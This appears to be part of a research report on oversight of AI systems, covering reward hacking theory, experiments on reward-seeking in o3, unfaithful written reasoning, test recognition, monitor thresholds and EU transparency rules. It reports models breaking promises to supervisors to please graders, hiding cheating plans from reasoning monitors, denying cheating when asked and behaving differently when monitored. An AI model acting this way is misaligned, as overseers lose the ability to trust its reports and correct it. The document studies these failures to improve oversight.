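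The developer could also give the agent some proxy reward for calling an engineer. With these four policies, any amount from 0.5 to 1 is safe. If the agent's chance of success could be anything from 0 to 1, only exactly 0.6 is safe. At 0.5, for example, an attempt with a 55% chance of success earns more proxy reward than calling an engineer, but its true reward is lower, at 5.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. On the set of all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them values every policy equally or both rank all policies identically. (The paper's abstract leaves out the second exception.) The proof is simplest for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result:

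1. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Some policy is then best under both, and some policy is worst under both.
2. Mix these two, playing the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both rewards rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum.
3. Take any other policy π. It has the same true reward as the mixture at some λ = α, and the same proxy reward as the mixture at some λ = β.
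4. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than π under one reward and worse under the other, which contradicts step 1.
5. So α = β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

In the server example, calling an engineer has α = 0.6, so the safe payment is 0.6.

The argument is different for policies without memory, because they can't remember the result of a coin toss and keep acting on it. Skalse and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Expected reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so policies with equal expected reward lie on a flat surface. If the surfaces for two rewards aren't parallel, some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Such a change exists in any region of policies that has volume, so limiting training to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic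 policies doesn't remove the conflict.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" states a theorem that, for any finite set of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the true reward and stops when two policies that it ranked differently first become equal, before any pair has reversed. As stated, the theorem includes sets with just two policies, but it fails for them because any proxy that distinguishes the two policies either agrees with the true order or reverses it.

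The guarantee is also weak, because it doesn't ensure that a natural proxy will be safe. In one of the paper's examples, a person wants a robot to clean three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is safe if it chooses definite sets of rooms to clean, but rewarding it for only one is unsafe, because it then earns more reward for cleaning that room than for cleaning the other two.

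None of these theorems implies that training will find a harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability far from guarantees hacking, and that their definition may be too strict. Under that definition, a proxy is hackable even if training would never reach any of the policies it misranks, such as one that has a dishwashing robot solve climate change.

### Do trained models pursue the score?

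The theorems on honest reporting assume a forecaster that chooses the report with the best expected score. Training on a score might produce such a forecaster, or a model that scores well out of habit, without choosing its reports for their score. The two are hard to tell apart when the grader, the automated process that scores outputs in training, rewards what the developer wants.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train two copies of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, and the other learns the reverse. If each copy writes code the way it thinks the grader likes, the model is reward-seeking. Teaching only the grader's preference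 would give an ambiguous result, since a model might reasonably assume that users want the same thing.

They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, which rewarded capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on some longer ones.

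Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| What the documents taught | Earlier version broke its promise | Later version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

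The later version mostly kept its promise when the grader wanted honesty, but mostly broke it when the company's leadership did. The 87% rate of broken promises in the leadership condition is close to the model's rate before it saw any documents, so it did not learn to break promises from the documents.

The method also gave sensible results on models with known training. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the original model. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the shift from 2 points to only 15.

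This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, but not that it usually does. The o3 results come from one training run, mostly on short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and finding no such effect. That result is hard to interpret too, because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably. An overseer therefore can't assume either that a model trained on a score will act like the forecaster in the theorems or that it won't.

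### Which traits does training spread?

Some researchers are borrowing mathematics from population genetics to predict when reward-seeking will spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) considers a behaviour that appears in a share π of a model's attempts and has an average advantage Ā, which measures how much better than the other attempts it scores. Each batch of training raises the behaviour's log-weight, which determines how likely the model is to produce it, by

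κη · π · Ā,

where κη is a constant of the training method. With equal advantages, a behaviour that starts in 20% of attempts gets 20 times the initial push of one that starts in 1%. So a rare behaviour can stay rare even if the reward favours it.

A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average into the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, and any change in the trait as it is passed on. In training, reward plays the role of reproductive success. A trait that tends to occur in high-reward outputs therefore has a positive covariance, even if it did nothing to earn the reward. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether training increased or decreased the feature, but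 not with the size of the change.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a general framework of this kind, called trait selection decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

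Adding training environments can favor reward-seeking over narrow tricks. Suppose 1,000 training batches are divided equally among the environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in 100 batches if there are 10 environments, but in only 10 if there are 100. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 1,000 either way. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. This is a problem for developers who want to use variety to stop a model from learning narrow tricks. But the prediction depends on reward-seeking working across environments, and the Olmo result shows that reward-seeking need not take hold.

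### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of bad intentions. This reasoning is faithful if it includes the considerations that determined what the model did.

Training can destroy this signal, as the opening example describes. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model hid its intentions but still cheated often. The experiment shows that ordinary training can lead a model to hack such a penalty, whereas the theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies only that the penalty is hackable.

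Written reasoning can be incomplete even without such a penalty. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues examined wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they took such actions without writing about graders. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, which used a monitor of the model's internal activations. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned. The monitor can make mistakes, so the 5% is less certain than a count of written statements.

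Overseers have trusted written reasoning partly because models needed it for hard problems, but models now need it less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on this work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this without instructions.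 Recent models also evade some monitors more often than earlier ones did.

Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable substitute. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models in an AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

### Tests that the model recognises

Overseers can test what a model does instead of relying on what it writes, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only during that test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

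This could make a large test much less informative. Suppose the model behaves well in all 500 scenarios of a test. If suspecting a test didn't affect its behavior, the overseer could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.6% of similar situations. But if the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the 20 scenarios where it had no suspicion count, and the limit rises to about 14%.

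However, the 96% doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work, because it might suspect a test just as often in ordinary tasks. If it did, its good behaviour in tests might carry over to real use. To find out, the overseer must measure how often the model suspects a test in real use, which is equivalent to a monitor's false positive rate. A model could also suspect a test without acting on that suspicion. There is some evidence that models do act on such cues, since AISI found that they sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are monitored.

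More realistic tests should help. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues planted beliefs through training partly because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may suspect a trap. In one transcript they selected, GPT-5.5 suspected a trap and wrote the code that users wanted. They doubt that their method will keep working if future models learn to notice planted beliefs.

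Training a model on the tests it fails may make those tests less useful. In earlier work that Højmark and colleagues cite, training against deceptive behaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. They suspect that such training can teach a model what graders reward in particular settings without changing what it does elsewhere. A developer can check this hypothesis by keeping some tests out of training and comparing the model's results on them with its results on the tests used in training.

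## How should an overseer decide which property to give up, and how much of it?

A developer who keeps some tests out of training gives up a chance to improve the model in return for results they can trust. Most of the theorems leave the overseer with a similar choice. They show which properties conflict, but the best choice also depends on what the signal is for and how much harm each error would do.

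### A procedure

1. Name the decision that the signal will serve.
2. List the properties that this decision needs, and ignore the others.
3. Check whether the theorem's assumptions hold.
4. Measure how large the conflict is.
5. Choose an operating point by comparing the costs of the errors.

The first step often removes the conflict, because few decisions need every property on a theorem's list.

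| Subject of the theorems | A decision | What naming the decision settles |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | Whether to advise an applicant to raise their income | The overseer needs the output at a higher income, which a direct query gives |
| Short explanations | Whether to let a payment system run unattended | A proven limit on large payments may be enough, without a short copy of the whole model |
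| Retraining | Which reason to give a refused applicant | The reason must fit the deployed model, so it may change with retraining (averaging over many models answers a different question) |
| Network internals | Whether to delete a variable to stop a behaviour | The overseer needs to know what deletion does, not which algorithm the network matches |
| Group fairness | Which of an agent's actions to review | Scores must be calibrated in each domain, but error rates may differ |
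| Calibration measures | How to reward a forecaster | A proper scoring rule is enough, even though honest forecasters get a nonzero error |
| Predictions that change outcomes | Whether to intervene | The forecast should say what happens without intervention |
| Hallucination | Whether to answer when unsure | If a wrong answer is worse than none, the model can give up answering everything |
| Training on a signal | Whether to use a test to measure or to train | A test used for measurement must stay out of training |

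The third step can also show that the overseer doesn't have to give up either property, because the theorem's assumptions may not hold. Calibration and equal error rates don't conflict if the groups have the same base rate, and a calibration measure can be exactly truthful if the forecaster submits forecasts of independent events as a batch. Even if the assumptions hold, the conflict may be too small to matter. For example, retraining often reverses the ranking of some pairs of correlated features but seldom that of others, so the overseer has to measure how often it does so for the pair in question.

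### Two settings for a monitor

An invented example illustrates the last step. An AI agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. Setting A of a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Setting B catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1%. A person reviews every alert, and we assume that a review always prevents the harm. The last two columns give the total loss, measured in reviews, under two assumptions about how bad a missed harm is.

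| | Harms caught | False alarms | Reviews | Total if a missed harm costs 100 reviews | Total if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Setting B | 60 | 1,000 | 1,060 | 5,060 | 41,060 |
| Setting A | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 | 11,089 | 20,089 |
| Review everything | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

A catches 30 more harmful actions than B but needs 9,029 more reviews, about 300 for each extra catch. A is therefore better than B only if catching a harmful action is worth more than about 300 reviews. By the same calculation, B is worth running if a catch is worth more than about 18 reviews, and reviewing everything is better than A only if a catch is worth more than about 99,000.

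An overseer choosing between two settings should compare the extra harms caught with the extra reviews required, because the average number of reviews per catch can mislead. If a missed harm counts as much as 200 reviews, setting B is better than setting A. Reviews and missed harms together are equivalent to 9,060 reviews under B and 12,089 under A, even though A averages only 112 reviews per catch.

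Plain accuracy is an even worse guide. Having no monitor counts as being right about roughly 99.99% of actions, compared with about 99.90% for B and 99.0% for A, so an overseer who chose by accuracy would pick the option that catches nothing.

The break-even point also depends on the base rate. If only 10 of the million actions were harmful, A would catch three more than B but still require almost the same number of extra reviews. Choosing A would then be justified only if catching one more harmful action were worth about 3,000 reviews.

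### The cost threshold

If the monitor gives each action a probability of harm, the overseer can decide one action at a time. Let c be the cost of a review, H the cost of a missed harm, and p the probability that the action is harmful. A review costs c. Skipping it costs p·H on average. The overseer should therefore review the action when p·H > c, or

p > c/H.

If missing a harm is 1,000 times as bad as doing a review, the threshold is 0.1%. If reviewers recognise only a share r of harmful actions, a review reduces the expected loss by r·p·H, and the threshold rises to c/(r·H). The same reasoning applies to confidence targets for language models, which determine whether a model answers or abstains.

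The rule treats the score as a true probability, so miscalibration leads to bad decisions. Suppose the threshold is 0.1%, which means that missing one harm is as bad as doing 1,000 reviews. If the monitor scores 10,000 actions at 0.05% when 0.3% of them are harmful, the overseer skips them all and misses 30 harms. Those harms are as bad as 30,000 reviews, and 10,000 reviews would have prevented them. If the monitor instead scores the actions at 0.3% when 0.05% are harmful, the overseer does 10,000 reviews to prevent five harms that are only as bad as 5,000 reviews.

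An error in a risk score changes the overseer's decision only if it puts the score on the wrong side of the review threshold. An action scored at 40% gets a review whether its true risk is 20% or 60%, so the overseer can tolerate poor calibration around 40% but not near a threshold of 0.1%. Calibration is hard to check at such low probabilities. Among 10,000 actions with a true risk of 0.1%, a reviewer would expect to find ten harmful ones, and chance would often move that number by three or more.

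Even a calibrated score can't help an overseer choose which actions to review if it gives every action the base rate, because the review rule then selects either all of them or none.

### Tolerances, expected costs and worst cases

An overseer who cannot say how much worse a missed harm is than a review might set fixed limits instead, such as catching at least 80% of harmful actions and wrongly flagging at most 0.5% of harmless ones. Inspectors can check such limits easily. Neither A nor B meets both limits, and mixing them doesn't help. Using A on a random 44% of actions and B on the rest brings the false alarm rate to 0.5% but catches only 73% of harmful actions. The overseer would have to relax a limit or find a better monitor. Fixed limits also imply a judgment about how bad a missed harm is, since anyone who chooses A over B is acting as if one missed harm is worse than 300 reviews.

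To minimise expected loss, the overseer has to say how many reviews a missed harm is equivalent to, but may know this number only roughly. Suppose it could be anything from 100 to 400, with every value equally likely. The average is 250, so B has the lower expected loss. An overseer who wants the smallest possible loss in the worst case would choose A, because at 400 reviews per harm A's loss is 14,089 and B's is 17,060. Another cautious rule minimises the largest regret, where regret is the extra loss from not having picked the better setting. That rule selects B, whose largest regret is 2,971, compared with 6,029 for A. An overseer who wants to guard against the worst case therefore needs to specify whether that means the largest loss or the largest regret.

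Worst-case reasoning is most appropriate when something, such as the monitored agent, selects the cases. A monitor that catches 90% of typical harmful actions may catch far fewer from an agent that has learned which ones the monitor misses. For ordinary accidents with known rates, expected loss is usually a better basis for the decision.

The overseer can also publish the trade-off curve, which gives the detection rate available at each false alarm rate. People who disagree about how bad a harm would be can then find the setting they would have chosen. Somebody must still choose the setting to use, and the curve may change when the agent starts doing different work. Publishing the curve could help an attacker, though the risk comes mainly from revealing details of what the monitor misses.

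The overseer should consider who bears each error. The developer pays for reviews, and users wait while reviewers check false alarms. A missed harm may fall on somebody who never used the system. Suppose such a harm costs as much as 1,000 reviews, but the developer expects to pay only a tenth of that. The developer will prefer B, which costs it the equivalent of 5,060 reviews instead of 11,089 with A, even though B's total cost to everyone is about 21,000 reviews higher. A regulator or an affected group therefore has reason to help set H. For a score that covers several groups of people, the accounting identity gives the net unfairness that must remain, but it doesn't determine which group should bear that unfairness.

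### Is every impossibility a design specification?

Guo argues that every impossibility result, read properly, gives engineers a rule. The model for this is an older computer science result that sorting n items by comparing pairs requires on the order of n·log n comparisons in the worst case. Programmers can use this limit to decide when to switch to a method that doesn't compare pairs, such as sorting numbers digit by digit.

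Guo's main example is a limit on how many reasoning steps a language model can take before its accuracy collapses. The limit is about 27 steps for a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The rule is to let the model reason in writing on problems that need no more steps than the limit, add redundant checks on problems that need up to twice as many, and hand longer problems to an external tool.

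The theorem only limits how fast the number of steps can grow with model size. The figure of 27 in this example comes from a curve fitted to twelve models, including old ones such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, so the designer of a newer model would have to measure again. Calculated failure rates need checking too. Guo considers a chain of 12 steps with a 3% chance of error at each, which fails 31% of the time. Redundant checks should cut this to 3.2% if errors are independent, but the measured rate was 4.7%.

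The theorems on oversight signals partly support Guo's view. The result on exclusive-or gives a boundary, a loss and a remedy. For risk scores, the overseer can calculate whether base rates differ and how large the conflict is, but the mathematics doesn't determine whether to give up calibration or equal error rates. Calculating the error bound for SHAP-like scores requires the model's largest curvature, which overseers of neural networks seldom know. The theorem on matching networks to algorithms gives no measure of loss.

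Guo says the principle would be weaker if some result implied only that engineers should avoid the problem entirely, and knows of no such result in the areas the thesis covers. That test is too easy to pass, because almost any impossibility result suggests relaxing some requirement. Showing which requirement to relax is harder. By Guo's own account, Arrow's theorem made that choice a research question but didn't answer it.

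The approach works better as a checklist. In a companion study of 2,147 failures in six deployed systems, a method that classified failures by Guo's limits detected faults with 89.3% accuracy, compared with 51.2% for a language model acting as judge. An overseer can use the same three categories to find out what is missing, such as a curvature bound or an agreed weight for harm.

### When should an agent ask for oversight?

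*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an agent that decides for itself when to ask for review, rather than leaving that decision to an outside monitor. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can correct or stop the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. In the main version, the agent and the human receive the same reward, which subtracts a large penalty for an unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing.

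In one of their experiments, the penalty for a violation was 50, and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. Assuming oversight prevents the violation, it is worthwhile in a single step when the risk of a violation exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4%. This is the same cost threshold, but with two people's costs added together.

Overman and Bayati prove that if any joint policy is safe, there is a safe one with the lowest oversight cost, and neither player can lower that cost alone while staying safe. They also prove that, under certain conditions, whenever the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking, the human doesn't lose. This is true by definition when the two share a reward, but the guarantee weakens quickly when their rewards differ. If each reward departs from a common one by at most κ per step, the human's loss is at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to the next step relative to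 the present one. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, the bound is 40, nearly the full penalty for an unsafe action.

Even a shared reward doesn't guarantee that the human and the agent learn to cooperate. In a single step with a 1% risk, the expected penalty is 0.5, which is more than the 0.2 that oversight subtracts from the reward. But if the human oversees less than 20% of the time, asking reduces the expected penalty by less than the 0.1 it subtracts from the reward, so the agent does better by not asking. The human likewise does better by not overseeing an agent that seldom asks. Once both have stopped, neither gains by changing alone, so learning algorithms that reliably reach a stable outcome can reach this one.

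The agent and the human learned to cooperate in both experiments. The first used a simulated grid with patches of lava that the agent hadn't met in training. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%. The second used 144 simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Language models with 30 billion parameters played both the agent and the human. After training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones.

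Those rates would be less impressive where harm is rare. Among the million actions in the monitoring example, they would produce about 39,000 needless requests. The agent would get help with about nine more harmful actions than setting A catches, or one for roughly every 3,100 extra reviews. Risky situations were common in the simulated tasks, making up two or three of the seven to ten in a typical task.

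In the model, the human also can't intervene when the agent doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati chose this to study what would make an agent defer voluntarily, and they present their method as a complement to outside monitoring. The method suits an agent that is unsure what its user wants. An agent that hides harmful actions would not ask, so the overseer would still need a monitor.

### What EU law requires

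The law can require some properties before the overseer makes any choice. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. As the European Commission's *Article 13* sets out, the company that provides such a system must make it transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and the circumstances that could affect it. Where applicable, they must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. When appropriate, they must also give its performance for specific groups.

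These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

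One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. The law presumes that a system complies if it meets the published standards, so these will strongly influence how transparent a system must be.

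The text of Article 13 doesn't imply that powerful systems can have explanations that are both simple and faithful, which Rao's theorem rules out. The Burden of Proof's *The Explainability Trilemma*, a blog post on AI assurance, argues that the article implicitly assumes this, but the word "complete" in the article describes the instructions, not an explanation of every output. A bank can interpret a risk score properly if it knows how well calibrated the score is, how often it is wrong and where it fails. The article also requires disclosure of performance by group, not equal performance across groups, so it doesn't demand the combination that the fairness theorems rule out.

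A future standard could still require something that Rao's theorem rules out. The Burden of Proof suggests it would be better to document which property the provider relaxed and by how much, on which inputs the explanation holds, and how the provider will notice when the inputs change. For example, an explanation may be accurate for every real patient and fail only on combinations of measurements that never occur.

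A more immediate danger is that providers will satisfy the duty with explanations that give users little information. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* says explainability techniques directly provide information relevant to explaining a system's output. The results on SHAP show that this depends on the technique and the question. Accuracy figures can mislead too, since a provider could truthfully report 99.99% accuracy for a monitor that never raises an alert.

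*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Interpretability* (Xin, Huang and Hooker, 2025) describes a case from insurance pricing in which a standard explanation hides what a model does. Insurers often use partial dependence plots to show how a feature such as age affects a model's predictions. For each age, the method writes that age into every customer's record and averages the model's predictions. Some of the altered records describe people who are unlikely to exist, such as young drivers with decades of experience. The researchers changed a model's predictions for such records until the plot looked neutral on age, while predictions for real customers stayed largely the same.

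In a simplified example, half of an insurer's customers are young drivers with little experience who pay 200, and the other half are old drivers with long experience who pay 100. If the model depends only on age, the plot shows 200 for young drivers and 100 for old ones. Changing the model to charge 100 to young drivers with long experience and 200 to old drivers with little experience affects nobody's price, because no such customers exist, but the plot then shows 150 at both ages.

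Huang and Hooker advise companies to compare the model's actual outputs for groups of real customers. In the example, this reveals the prices of 200 and 100, but not whether the difference is justified, because age and experience always go together among these customers. To judge that, the overseer would need claims data and a view on which differences in risk an insurer may charge for.
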